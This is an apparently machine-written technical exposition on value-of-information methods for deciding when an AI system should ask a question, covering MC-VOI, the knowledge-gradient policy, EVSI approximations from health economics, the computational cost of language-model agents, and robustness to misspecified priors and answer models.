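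The method uses the logarithm of the odds because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. In the folder example, the prior odds that the user wants the deletion are 49 to 1 and the break-even odds are 4 to 1, so evidence must lower the log-odds by $\ln(49/4) \approx 2.51$ to change the decision. One "no" from a reviewer who is right 90% of the time lowers them by $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, which is slightly too little, but two lower them by 4.39, which is enough.

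When there are many answers, their total effect on the log-odds is approximately normal, by the central limit theorem. The system then needs only the mean and variance of this total in each of the two possible states to calculate the probability that the evidence will cross the threshold.

For example, suppose 50 reviewers are each right only 60% of the time. "No" answers must outnumber "yes" answers by at least seven before the assistant changes its decision, so the first answer is worthless on its own. All 50 answers together are worth about 0.46 (the normal approximation gives about 0.47). At 0.1 each, they would cost 5, more than ten times what they are worth, so the assistant should not use these reviewers unless they are nearly free.

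Heckerman and colleagues consider batches of tests only when no single test is worth its cost. They rank the tests by one-step value minus cost, then calculate the value of the first two together, the first three, and so on. If any of these batches is worth its cost, the system performs the first test and repeats the calculation.

This method checks only as many batches as there are tests, but its ranking can lead to a poor choice of batch. If every test is worthless alone, the ranking puts the cheapest tests first, whether or not they are useful together. The method also requires the test results to be independent of each other once the true state is known, although Heckerman and colleagues show how to combine some related tests into groups that satisfy this condition.

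### Simulating long sequences of answers

A batch calculation assumes that the system will collect every answer before it decides. A real system can stop partway, so the calculation understates the value of asking. In the folder example, a fixed batch of two questions nets 0.35, but the option to stop after a first "yes" raises this to 0.44.

Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, account for this option by simulation. They tested their method, MC-VOI, on Galaxy Zoo, a project in which more than 100,000 volunteers classified photographs of galaxies. A system could pay for one vote at a time on a galaxy's type and had to decide when to stop and give its own answer. For each galaxy, MC-VOI does the following:

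1. It simulates a full sequence of votes, as if the system always paid for another until no more were available.
2. It draws a correct answer at random from the probabilities the system would hold at the end of that sequence.
3. It goes back through the sequence and scores what the system would have earned by stopping at each point.
4. It repeats this many times, builds a tree of the sequences, and calculates whether stopping or continuing is worth more on average at each point.

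A single simulation provides information about every stopping point, including distant ones. Kamar and Horvitz note that ordinary Monte Carlo tree search first explores the next few votes and may need very many simulations to reach the later ones.

With few simulations, MC-VOI can make continuing look better than it is. If it has simulated a point only once, it compares stopping and continuing using the outcome of that one sequence, which a real system would not have when making the choice. As the number of simulations grows, this bias disappears, and the estimates converge to the true value of each choice if the method's probabilities are right.

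The test used 1,000 galaxies with an average of 44 votes each. A correct answer earned one dollar, and the price of a vote ranged from 0.01 cents to 1 cent. The system's initial prediction, based on features of the photograph, was right about 88% of the time, and using all the votes raised this to about 98%. No single vote was informative enough to change an initial prediction, so rules based only on the value of the next vote did exactly as well as requesting no votes.

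Looking a little further ahead did not solve the problem. Kamar and Horvitz tried planning 11 and 16 votes ahead, as well as two standard forms of Monte Carlo tree search. On many galaxies, all these methods stopped too early, even with more computing time. MC-VOI did better. When votes cost 0.01 cents each, it matched the accuracy of collecting every vote while using 54% of them.

At that price, the method saves very little money, because all 44 votes for an average galaxy cost less than half a cent. The saving would matter more if each vote took a minute of an expert's time. The test also counted an answer as correct if it matched the volunteers' eventual consensus, which required at least 80% of them to agree. The method therefore learned when it could predict that consensus, which may differ from the galaxy's true type.

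In a second test, a simulated assistant had to recognise which of ten users was in front of its camera. The images gave little information about the user's identity at first and more later on. MC-VOI again outperformed the other planning methods, and its lead grew as the penalty for each image increased and as the maximum number of images rose from 25 to 100.

The most complete remedy is to treat the whole exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the approach that Active Teacher Selection takes when choosing among teachers. Let $V(p)$ be the value of the best decision at the current probabilities $p$, as before, let $W(p)$ be the value of following the best plan from there, and let $c_q$ be the cost of question $q$. Then

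$$W(p) = \max\left\{V(p),\ \max_q\left[-c_q + \sum_y P(y\mid q)\,W(p_y)\right]\right\}$$

where $p_y$ is the posterior after answer $y$. The one-step rule uses the same formula with $V(p_y)$ in place of $W(p_y)$, which assumes that the system will stop after the next answer. Solving the full equation produces the plan that nets 0.58 in the folder example. It also handles questions of different kinds, such as those about the two colleagues, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible questions and answers grows.

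### When one step is enough

If the system can ask only one question, the one-step estimate is exact. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (2017) models sources that all help to estimate the same unknown quantity, and shows that at the last chance to learn, choosing the sources that leave the smallest variance is optimal whatever the payoffs are.

A designer can also use the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) to tell when planning ahead is unnecessary. In the folder example, the EVPI is 0.08 at a prior of 0.998, so no series of questions at 0.1 each could be worthwhile. At a prior of 0.98, the EVPI is 0.8, so a series of questions might be worthwhile even if one answer has an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of zero.

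Diminishing returns are a more general condition. If a batch is never worth more than the sum of the values of its separate answers, and no answer is worth its cost, then no batch is worth its total cost. This applies to batches chosen in advance. If the system can choose each question after hearing the last answer, returns must also diminish after every possible series of answers. The folder example shows how this can fail, since a second reviewer's answer is worth nothing after a "yes" but 4.74 after a "no".

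Researchers have studied these conditions most closely for the knowledge-gradient policy, a one-step rule for finding the best of several alternatives with a fixed number of measurements. If $\mu_x$ is the current estimate for alternative $x$ and $\mu'_x$ is the estimate after the next measurement, the policy measures whichever alternative $z$ has the highest

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_x \mu'_x \mid \text{measure } z\right] - \max_x \mu_x$$

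This is the EVSI of one measurement. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, list three cases in which the policy has a strong guarantee:

- It is optimal if only one measurement remains.
- It is optimal for any number of measurements if there are only two alternatives.
- It is certain to find the best alternative eventually as the number of measurements grows without limit.

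The second guarantee is consistent with the folder example, which also has two alternatives. The knowledge-gradient policy has a fixed number of measurements and only selects what to measure, so it avoids judging whether another measurement is worth making, which the one-step rule gets wrong with the folder. A designer could therefore fix the number of questions in advance and use one-step values only to choose which to ask. This doesn't help when every one-step value is exactly zero, as can happen with yes-or-no answers, because the values then give no basis for choosing one question over another.

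For more than two alternatives, Wang and Powell prove that the policy achieves at least 63% of the best possible value if the value of information is submodular. However, this guarantee uses an unusual score that values each allocation of measurements as if the results had not influenced it. The corresponding guarantee for the usual score requires returns to diminish after every possible series of results. Wang and Powell show that this condition fails whenever the prior is normal, the alternatives are independent and the measurements are noisy.

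Submodularity is more likely to hold when answers are accurate. Wang and Powell prove that with two alternatives, it holds if the prior estimates are equal, or once the system has measured both enough times. This may explain why planning two analyses ahead made no difference in the simulated RSV trials, where each step covered a whole batch of patients and so was already quite informative.

One-step rules often work well in practice. Boutilier and colleagues tested one on a film-rating data set with 1,003 films and 5,831 users. It improved recommendations more than asking about random films or the films with the most varied ratings. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which a one-step rule hardly reduced the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. In Wang and Powell's simulations, the knowledge-gradient policy matched or beat the alternatives, especially early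 on, but no policy was best on every problem.

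## How much computation does it take?

In the folder example, one question has two answers, two possible states and two decisions, so a system can find its exact value by adding up eight products. Most real problems have too many states or answers to list, so the system has to estimate the expected value of sample information (EVSI) by simulation. Even a one-step estimate can take a lot of computation.

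### Nested simulation

The most direct method is nested Monte Carlo simulation, in which one loop of random draws runs inside another. For each question, the system does the following:

1. It draws a true state from its prior.
2. It draws an answer from the answer model, given that state.
3. It updates its beliefs on that answer and draws a new set of states from the posterior.
4. It averages the utility of each decision over those states and records the highest average.
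5. It repeats these steps many times, averages the recorded values, and subtracts the value of the best decision without asking.

With ten questions, 1,000 simulated answers to each, 1,000 posterior draws per answer and five decisions, the system evaluates a utility 10 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 5 = 50 million times. If every question is yes-or-no, it can consider both answers instead of simulating 1,000, which cuts the count to 100,000. That many evaluations is trivial when the utility is a line of arithmetic, but not when each one requires running a disease model or calling a language model.

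Looking further ahead multiplies the work, because the system has to consider every possible second question after every answer to the first. Ten yes-or-no questions give 20 branches at one step, 400 at two, 8,000 at three and 3.2 million at five. At the end of each branch, the system has to find the best decision. Sometimes branches merge, which reduces the work. If the reviewers in the folder example are interchangeable, only the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers matter, so the more than one million possible sequences of 20 answers reduce to 21 possible totals.

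Accurate estimates also take a lot of computation. *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) proves that the mean squared error shrinks at a rate of $1/S + 1/R$, where $S$ is the number of simulated answers and $R$ is the number of posterior draws for each. Increasing only one of them soon stops helping. To be sure of halving the typical error, the system has to quadruple both, which takes 16 times the work, compared with four times for an ordinary average. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) bounds the error for repeated nesting, with a separate term for each level. A system that simulates answers two questions ahead has three levels, so by this bound it may need 64 times the work to halve its error.

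### Why noisy estimates come out too high

Nested simulation also tends to overestimate the value of a question. Suppose the assistant in the folder example can consult the reviewer who is right 55% of the time, whose answer is worth nothing. After a "no" from this reviewer, deleting the folder is still worth 1.13, so the assistant should delete it. If the assistant estimates that value from 100 posterior draws, each worth +10 or -40, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.9. The errors don't cancel out, because the assistant keeps estimates that are too high but replaces any estimate below zero with 0, expecting to leave the folder alone. Averaged over both answers, the worthless question seems to be worth about 0.16, so an assistant that asks whenever a question seems worth more than 0.1 would ask it.

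With 1,000 posterior draws, the bias falls to about 0.003. Simulating more answers with only 100 draws each would not reduce it at all.

The bias comes from the same inequality used to prove that free information can't hurt on average. Random error spreads out the system's estimates just as real evidence does, so it also raises the average of the highest estimate.

Picking the best of several questions adds to the problem. If five questions are all worthless and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.12 on average. Dong and colleagues' language-model system picks the highest estimate among five candidate questions at every turn, which may partly explain why it tends to overvalue them.

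One remedy is to choose the decision with one set of draws and estimate its value with a fresh set. This estimate tends to be too low, because a wrongly chosen decision is worth less than the best one. If the high and low estimates both exceed the price of the question, the system can be fairly confident that the question is worth asking.

### Four faster methods

Health economists needed shortcuts because their models are slow and their trials have many possible results. Four are now in common use, and *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) gives step-by-step instructions for each.

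All four start from a table that health economists usually have already. To make it, economists draw thousands of sets of inputs from the prior, run the model on each set, and record the net benefit of every treatment. Nested simulation would then rerun the model thousands of times for each possible trial result to find the average net benefit given that result. The faster methods estimate these averages with far fewer additional runs, or none.

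With regression, the analyst simulates one trial result for each row of the table, summarises it in a few numbers, and fits a curve that predicts net benefit from the summary. The fitted values are the averages the analyst needs.

The folder example shows why this works. If we simulate 1,000 folders, 850 of which their users want to delete, and one answer for each from the reviewer who is right 90% of the time, then on average 220 folders get a "no". Users want to delete 85 of those and keep the other 135. The average utility of deleting the 220 is (85 × 10 - 135 × 40) / 220 = -20.68, which matches the result from Bayes' rule. For a question with a few possible answers, regression therefore just means grouping the simulated cases by answer and averaging the utilities in each group, with no inner loop.

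The method assumes that the summary keeps everything relevant in the data and that the curve fits well. Kunst and colleagues warn that the curve becomes hard to fit well when a study measures more than five or six outcomes.

In **importance sampling**, the analyst reuses the rows of the table but weights each one by the probability of the simulated trial result if that row's inputs were true. After a "no" in the folder example, each folder the user wants to delete gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the others gets 0.9, so the weighted average is again -20.68.

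This method requires an explicit formula for the probability of the data. It works well with many outcomes but badly with large trials, where any particular result is extremely improbable under almost every row. It is also slow with a long table because the analyst has to compare every simulated result with every row, which takes 25 million comparisons for 5,000 simulated results and 5,000 rows.

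**Gaussian approximation.** The analyst fits a curve that predicts net benefit from the uncertain inputs themselves, then works out how far a trial would move the estimate of each input. This depends on how many patients' worth of evidence the prior already contains, $n_0$. If beliefs are roughly normal, a trial of $N$ patients gives an estimate whose variance, before anyone sees the data, is the prior variance multiplied by

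$$\frac{N}{N+n_0}$$

In the earlier example of a trial with a normal prior, the prior carries as much information as 64 pairs of patients. For a trial of 200 pairs, the fraction is 200/264, which reduces the standard deviation from £1,000 to £870, as in the earlier table. The approximation is exact there because everything is normal. It can be inaccurate when $n_0$ is small and, like regression, it has difficulty with more than five or six inputs. Once the analyst knows $n_0$, trying another sample size takes almost no computation.

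With **moment matching**, the analyst still runs the nested simulation, but for only 30 to 50 carefully spaced trial results, and uses it only to estimate how much the trial would reduce the variance of the net benefit. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo* (Heath and Baio, 2017) gives an example with a trial of 20 patients. The variance of the net benefit is 722 before the trial and 406 on average afterwards, so the trial reduces it by 316 on average. Knowing the treatment's cure rate exactly would reduce it by 391. The analyst takes the net benefit calculated for each possible cure rate and multiplies its distance from the mean by $\sqrt{316/391} \approx 0.90$. The EVSI is the average value of the best decision over these adjusted net benefits, minus the value of the best decision now.

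Moment matching assumes that imperfect data produce the same pattern of estimates as perfect information, only less spread out. It can fail for studies with fewer than ten patients, and it works best when the study addresses a large share of the total uncertainty.

### Running times and accuracy

In *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019), Heath, Kunst and colleagues tested the four methods on three health models. The group included the methods' developers. The nested simulation used 100,000 simulated trials with 100,000 posterior draws each, or 10 billion model runs per estimate.

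| Model | Nested simulation | Regression | Importance sampling | Gaussian approximation | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects of chemotherapy | 42 days | 6.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Chronic pain, five sample sizes | 155 days | 12 minutes | 86 minutes | 22 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Screening for bowel cancer, several sample sizes | Not feasible | 27 minutes | 91 minutes | 7 minutes | 8.2 hours |

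The nested times are totals across all processors, and they come from a different machine. Importance sampling also had an advantage in the first row, because it used only 20,000 of the 100,000 simulated sets of inputs. With all 100,000, it would have taken more than two hours. Moment matching took a long time for bowel cancer because it had to rerun a slow model 250,000 times.

All four methods came close to the nested estimate for chemotherapy. Over 200 repetitions, only moment matching produced a 95% range that included it, but its results also varied the most. For chronic pain, the ranges for moment matching and importance sampling included the nested estimate at every sample size. Regression gave the most consistent results there when patients' scores were summarised by a pair of geometric means, but it gave wrong answers with their ordinary mean and variance.

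There was no nested estimate to check the bowel cancer results against. The methods broadly agreed, except that importance sampling failed at 1,500 participants. Heath and colleagues warn that even a small error per patient can change the recommendation for a common disease, because the analyst multiplies that error by the number of patients.

Faster methods let designers compare many possible studies. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2018), in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes*, considered a questionnaire for people with chronic pain, with or without a £5 reward for replying. The reward would raise the response rate from 68.7% to 75.7%, but roughly double the cost per person. Moment matching took 331 seconds to evaluate both designs at every size from 10 to 150 people, while nested simulation took about 311 days to evaluate five sizes of each.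 The best choice according to moment matching was 27 questionnaires with no reward.

### Limits on exact calculation

These shortcuts are all approximations. Krause and Guestrin prove that no exact method is fast on every problem unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

They start with naive Bayes models, in which several observations all depend on one hidden cause and are otherwise independent. Even here, calculating the decision value of a set of observations is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a class that includes counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. Finding just one way is already NP-complete, and computer scientists believe counting them all is harder still. The folder example avoids this difficulty because its reviewers are interchangeable.

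Krause and Guestrin also prove that no fast method can always get within a fixed factor of the right value unless P = NP. Simulation is still useful because its error is absolute. It can estimate the value of a batch of answers at 0.50, give or take 0.01, but it can't reliably distinguish a value of 0.000001 from zero, which a system that pays for each question rarely needs to do.

Choosing the best set of observations is harder than valuing one set. Krause and Guestrin study this problem in polytrees, networks of causes and effects that contain no loops even if you ignore the direction of the arrows. The problem is NP^PP-complete for these networks. Roughly, there are too many sets to try them all, and checking even one can be as hard as a counting problem.

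Chains are an exception. In a chain, each unknown depends directly only on its neighbours, as hourly temperatures approximately do. Observing one unknown makes the parts on either side independent of each other, so an algorithm can solve short stretches and combine the results. For $n$ unknowns and a budget of $B$ observations of equal cost, this takes about $Bn^3/6$ evaluations. Choosing which 10 words of a 50-word sentence an expert should label takes about 210,000 evaluations, compared with about 10 billion possible sets of ten. But Krause and Guestrin prove that the problem is as hard for two linked chains as for polytrees.

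An exact plan can be noticeably better than a greedy one. In a test on labelling DNA sequences, six expert labels chosen by the optimal algorithm led to 25% fewer errors than six chosen greedily.

### Counting a language model's calls

A language-model agent usually has only a few interpretations, questions and answers to consider, but the analysis can still take a lot of computation because each step can require a call to the model.

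Dong and colleagues' procedure for guessing an animal needs about 22 model calls per turn: one for the current probabilities, one to write five questions, five to predict the answers, and 15 to update the probabilities after each possible "yes", "no" or "maybe". With GPT-4.1, each game took about 11 questions and also needed calls to decide when to stop, for a total of roughly 260 calls. Looking two questions ahead would multiply the work per turn by about 15.

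Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' REVOIR simulates 25 answers per decision, one for each pairing of question and interpretation. After each answer, it updates its beliefs, writes a new reply and scores it. This takes at least 100 model calls per decision, or about 300 if it scores each interpretation separately. The researchers assume that computation matters little compared with the user's time, but they ran their widest range of settings only on a small model because of the computation required. Alternatives can also need a lot of computation. An agent that sampled several replies and took a vote beat REVOIR's better settings only when it used up to two to four times as many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

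Caching the context can greatly reduce the computation. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) measured how many extra tokens an agent uses to check whether its proposed action is right. The check takes 7,559 extra tokens if the model rereads the whole context, about as many as the agent's own step, but only 33 if the context is already cached. Value-of-information calculations should benefit in the same way, because every simulated answer follows the same conversation. With a context of 7,500 tokens, 22 calls would read 165,000 tokens without a cache, but under 10,000 with one if each call added 100.

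Giving the recipient less to read can also take more computation. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) compared two ways for one AI agent to get information from others. When the agent asked a specific question, it received 28 tokens, compared with 61 when the others sent a fixed set of information. But asking took three model calls instead of one, and used 15,654 tokens of computation instead of 4,740.

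### When calculating costs more than asking

Suppose a system is considering whether to ask one particular question. If it always asks, it can waste at most the resources that asking uses. Calculating first can therefore never save more than that, and if the calculation would use more resources than asking, the system should skip it and either ask or act. If 60% of its questions turn out to be worthless, a perfect calculation would save, on average, 60% of the resources used per question by skipping the worthless ones. A calculation that chooses among several questions can be worth more, because it may find a better one.

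For example, suppose a million tokens cost one dollar and an interruption takes 30 seconds from someone paid 30 dollars an hour. The interruption costs 25 cents. Reading 10,000 tokens to decide whether to interrupt costs one cent, but reading 165,000 costs 16.5 cents, which is hard to justify unless most questions are unnecessary.

Calculating the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is often enough to decide against asking a question, so the system doesn't need to simulate any answers. In Dong and colleagues' system, this would take one call instead of 22. When the task is to guess correctly, the EVPI is the reward multiplied by the probability that the best guess is wrong. If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.05 and guessing the right animal is worth 1, the system can stop as soon as it is more than 95% confident. A correct diagnosis is worth 10, so the system would have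 to be more than 99.5% confident to stop, which means that checking the EVPI first saves the least computation when the stakes are high.

A system can also screen questions by topic, using the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI). In the folder example, knowing whether a backup exists is worth 1.0, so the assistant can reject any question about backups if the burden of asking it exceeds 1.0, without modelling how accurate the answer would be. Heath and Baio recommend this check before any EVSI calculation. For the chronic pain model, it showed that two measures of patients' quality of life accounted for about 79% of the uncertainty in the decision, so the questionnaire covered only those.

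### Doing the calculation in advance

A system that faces similar decisions repeatedly can do most of the computation beforehand. For chains, Krause and Guestrin's algorithm calculates a complete plan and stores it in tables, so a small sensor can look up which observation to make next. In the folder example, the assistant would need to store only two numbers: how far "yes" must be ahead for it to stop asking, and how far "no" must be ahead.

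Conversations vary too much to list in a table, but developers can train the agent to decide when to ask. They could run the full calculation on many simulated conversations and train the agent to make the same choices, or they could reward it for good results and penalize it for asking questions. The agent could then make each decision in a single call. Running the animal procedure on 10,000 simulated games would take about 2.6 million calls, but developers would need to do this only once.

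However, the trained agent depends on the simulated users and costs used in training. Dong and colleagues note that this approach usually needs a carefully designed simulation for each task. If the cost of interrupting people changes, an explicit calculation needs one new number, while a trained agent may need retraining unless it learned to take the cost as an input.

Training an agent to ask questions doesn't guarantee that it will ask useful ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to imitate how a model that knew the right answer asked about ambiguous requests. The small model asked two or three questions per request and scored about 0.45, lower than the 0.495 it would have scored by answering immediately. This is weak evidence against training in general, because the model never learned from value-of-information calculations.

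Developers can also train a model to do only the step that takes the most computation. *LProp* (2026) replaces repeated sampling with a learned rule for updating an agent's uncertainty when new evidence arrives. On one set of yes-or-no questions, it was more accurate than two sampling methods and used 578 tokens per question, compared with 4,733 and 4,489 for those methods. Across eight settings, it used an average of 61% and 71% fewer tokens than the two methods. A system built this way could learn to predict how each answer would change its beliefs, but still calculate the value of asking from explicit utilities and costs that its designers can inspect and change.

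## What happens when the prior or the model of the answerer is wrong?

A system that calculates the value of information uses its own probabilities both to decide whether a question is worth asking and to interpret the answer. If those probabilities don't match reality, which statisticians call misspecification, the system may skip the question that would have corrected it, or ask the question and draw the wrong conclusion.

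### An overconfident prior

In the folder example, deleting is worth +10 if the user wants it and -40 if not. Suppose users want the deletion 85% of the time. One answer from a reviewer who is right 90% of the time is then worth 4.55. But the assistant believes that users want the deletion 99% of the time. Even a "no" wouldn't change its decision, so it values the answer at 0 and doesn't ask.

Forcing the agent to ask wouldn't help. It would be told "no" for about 22% of the folders and delete them anyway, and it would have the same reason to ignore an unprompted objection. It expects to earn 9.5 per folder but earns 2.5, when following the reviewer's answers would have earned it 7.05. It also calculates an expected value of perfect information (EVPI) of 0.4, when the true figure is 6.0, so screening questions by EVPI would reject any that costs more than 0.4.

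Planning ahead gives this assistant some protection. Two "no" answers from independent reviewers would lower its probability from 0.99 to 0.55, which is enough to change the decision. The assistant can plan to ask one reviewer, then a second only if the first says "no". It values this plan at 0.225 before costs, just enough to make the plan worthwhile at 0.2 per question. The true gain is about 4.8 per folder before costs, more than 20 times what the assistant expects.

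Underconfidence does less harm here. Suppose users want 99% of the deletions but the assistant believes they want 85%. It asks about every folder, follows the answers and earns 8.87 instead of 9.5, so it loses 0.63 plus the penalty for asking. The overconfident assistant loses 4.55 minus that penalty. If the penalty is 0.5, underconfidence loses 1.13 and overconfidence loses 4.05. Underconfidence becomes the worse mistake once the penalty exceeds about 2.

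### Wrong assumptions about the answerer

Now suppose that the prior is 0.98 and is correct, but the assistant's answer model is wrong. The assistant assumes that two reviewers make mistakes independently, and calculates that their answers are together worth 0.55. In fact the reviewers always agree, perhaps because both judge a folder by the same misleading name.

If both say "no", the assistant lowers its probability to 0.377 and leaves the folder alone. But the second "no" only repeats the first, so the right probability is 0.845, and deleting the folder is still worth 2.24. The assistant expects two "no" answers for 2.6% of folders and gets them for 11.6%. The true value of the two answers, before costs, is

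$$0.02 \times 0.9 \times 40 - 0.98 \times 0.1 \times 10 = -0.26$$

The assistant would have done better without the answers, even if they were free. The theorem that free information can't hurt on average doesn't apply when the answer model is wrong. Whether the answers hurt depends on how often the second reviewer copies the first. If that happens 68% of the time, the two answers are worth nothing, and above that rate they do harm.

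In reward learning, a wrong model of the answerer can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and C is better than B by 2, so C is the best option. A person compares A with B carefully, with a $\beta$ of 2, and picks A 88% of the time. The same person compares C with B in a hurry, with a $\beta$ of 0.5, and picks C 73% of the time. A system that assumes a $\beta$ of 1 for both comparisons will estimate that A is better than B by 2 and that C is better than B by only 1, so it will recommend A.

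More of the same answers only make the system more certain. Eventually its estimate of the value of directly comparing A with C falls to almost nothing, although a few of those comparisons would reveal the mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's consistency varies more by topic than by person, which makes this kind of error plausible.

### A truth that the model leaves out

A model can also omit something that affects the decision. Suppose a colleague relies on 10% of the folders, and deleting one of those loses 40 whatever the user wants. The assistant's model doesn't include colleagues, so even with a correct prior of 0.85 for the user's wishes, it expects 2.5 from deleting without asking but gets 0.9 × 2.5 - 0.1 × 40 = -1.75 on average.

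If the assistant asked whether anyone else used a folder, and kept any folder that someone did, it would earn 2.25. That is 4.0 more than it would earn by deleting everything, so the question is worth 4.0. But the assistant calculates the question's value as zero, because its model doesn't connect the answer to the result of deleting.

If the prior omits a possibility, Bayes' rule can't add it back. The rule multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the answer would be if that possibility were true, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

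The formula for a question's value has the same limitation. It counts the benefit of distinguishing between the possibilities in the model, but not the benefit of discovering that the model has left some out. It averages over the answers the model predicts and assumes the system will interpret each one using that same model. An answer that would prove the model wrong gets a very low probability, and if it arrives anyway, the system has to attribute it to something already in the model, such as a reviewer's mistake.

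### When the choice of questions makes the error worse

More answers will usually correct a bad prior, provided that it gives the truth some probability and the system keeps asking. They may not correct a model that leaves the truth out. Under fairly general conditions, the system's beliefs then settle on the version of the model that best fits the answers it has collected. If the system asks question $q$ in a share $d(q)$ of cases, this is the $\theta$ that minimises

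$$\sum_q d(q)\,D\big(P^*(y\mid q)\,\|\,P(y\mid q,\theta)\big)$$

where $P^*$ gives the real probabilities of the answers and $D$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit them. If one version of the model is exactly right, it makes every term zero, so it gives the best fit whatever the system asks. If no version is right, the best fit depends on $d(q)$, and the system chose those questions with the wrong model.

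*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) shows how large the effect can be in a test where a system fits a straight line to data from a true curve, $y = 1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$, with $x$ between -4 and 4. With measurements at many random points, the system settles on the best available line, $y = -1.67 + 2x$, which has a mean squared error of 5.7.

For a straight-line model, the expected information gain is always highest at one end of the range, so a system that maximizes it measures only at -4 and 4 and settles on $y = -7 + 2x$. The mean squared error is then 34.1, and more measurements at the two ends will not reduce it.

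One measurement in the middle would expose the problem, since the true value at 0 is 1 and the line predicts -7. But if the system started with a nearly flat prior and has taken five measurements at each end, it calculates that a measurement at 0 would provide 0.07 bits of information and another at an end would provide 0.13, so it measures at an end again.

Tang and colleagues ran simulations that allowed ten measurements. When the model had the wrong form, choosing measurements by information gain produced larger errors than choosing them at random, and the results varied widely. The two methods did about equally well when the model had the right form.

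Tang and colleagues divide the error into parts. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best version of the model and $\hat f$ the version that the system has learned. Averaged over the cases that the system will face,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

For the line fitted at the two ends, the terms on the right are 5.7, 28.4 and 0. With more complicated models, the last term can be negative, which means that errors in what the system learned partly cancel errors in the model itself. Tang and colleagues call this de-amplification. They argue that a good set of questions should be informative, representative of the cases the system will face, and de-amplifying.

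Their selection rule multiplies together a score for each of these properties. To estimate de-amplification, they train a second model to disagree with the first and favour questions on which the two differ most. This measures the size of the disagreement but not its direction, which also affects cancellation, so the support for this part of the rule comes from the experiments.

With well-chosen settings, the rule had the lowest error in all three of Tang and colleagues' tests with a wrong model, which involved fitting a curve, locating the sources of a signal, and timing blood samples. In the curve-fitting test, it did not visibly raise the error when the model was right. With badly chosen settings, however, the rule did worse than random choice in at least one version of each test. Tang and colleagues leave how to choose the settings to future work.

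### Giving each answer less weight

Another approach is to make the system learn less from each answer. Instead of multiplying the prior by the likelihood, the system multiplies it by the likelihood raised to a power $\omega$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta\mid y) \propto p(\theta)\,P(y\mid\theta)^{\omega}$$

In the folder example, a "no" from a reviewer who is right 90% of the time normally divides the odds that the user wants the deletion by 9. If $\omega$ is 0.5, each "no" divides them by 3, so two divide them by 9. This is correct for two reviewers who always agree, and it prevents the loss of 0.26. If the reviewers are independent, the assistant misses the gain of 0.55. An overconfident assistant also becomes harder to correct. At a prior of 0.99, it needs three "no" answers instead of two to change its decision.

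*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses weakened updates of this kind both to choose questions and to learn from the answers. Some versions also give less weight to answers far from what the model predicts. One of the paper's tests involves choosing when to take a blood sample from each of five simulated patients. The table shows how far the model's final predictions were from the real measurements, where 0 is a perfect match.

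| Situation | Standard design | Robust design |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 0.111 | 0.348 |
| Half of the measurements are too low | 0.516 | 0.367 |
| The size of the random errors is wrong | 0.237 | 0.204 |

The robust design adds more error when the model is right than it removes in either of the other cases. If a designer chose between the two methods by averaging these errors, the robust design would be better only if the chance of corrupted measurements was above about 61%.

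Barlas and colleagues also tested a task closer to an oversight query, in which a simulated person says on a sliding scale how much they prefer one basket of goods to another. After ten questions, the system predicts the person's other answers. These are its average errors on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Situation | Standard design | Robust update, chosen questions | Robust update, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
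| The person answers as the model assumes | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.131 |
| 40% of the answers are far too low | 0.205 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| The answers are noisier than the model assumes | 0.346 | 0.322 | 0.354 |

The robust update clearly helped when many answers were corrupted, and it did no visible harm when the model was right. The differences in results between chosen and random questions are small enough that they could be due to chance. In the test with corrupted answers, choosing the questions took about 67% more computing time than picking them at random.

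The robust methods did badly in some cases where the prior was wrong. In a test that fitted a straight line, the true coefficients were up to ten standard deviations from the centre of the prior. One robust method, which Barlas and colleagues took from earlier work, discounted correct measurements because they were far from its predictions. Its final error was 0.94, compared with 0.13 for the standard method. Barlas and colleagues' own version increases its discounting of surprising measurements more gradually, and its final error was 0.08.

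A system that receives a surprising answer has to decide whether the answer or its own prior is wrong. If it always assumes the answer is wrong, it will keep a bad prior. Barlas and colleagues considered the likely faults of each task when choosing how much weight to give the answers, but a designer who doesn't know what is wrong can't choose the weight this way.

### Designing against an adversary

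Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive a similar update from a game. The experimenter chooses how to design an experiment. An imagined adversary then changes the prior and the answer model to make the results as uninformative as possible, without moving more than a set distance from the original model. The experimenter's best response is to raise the likelihood to a power $\alpha$, which gets smaller as the allowed distance grows. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the score for a question is approximately

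$$I_\alpha(q) \approx I(q) - \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid y)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

where $I(q)$ is the ordinary expected information gain. The score therefore penalises questions that might reveal a lot or very little.

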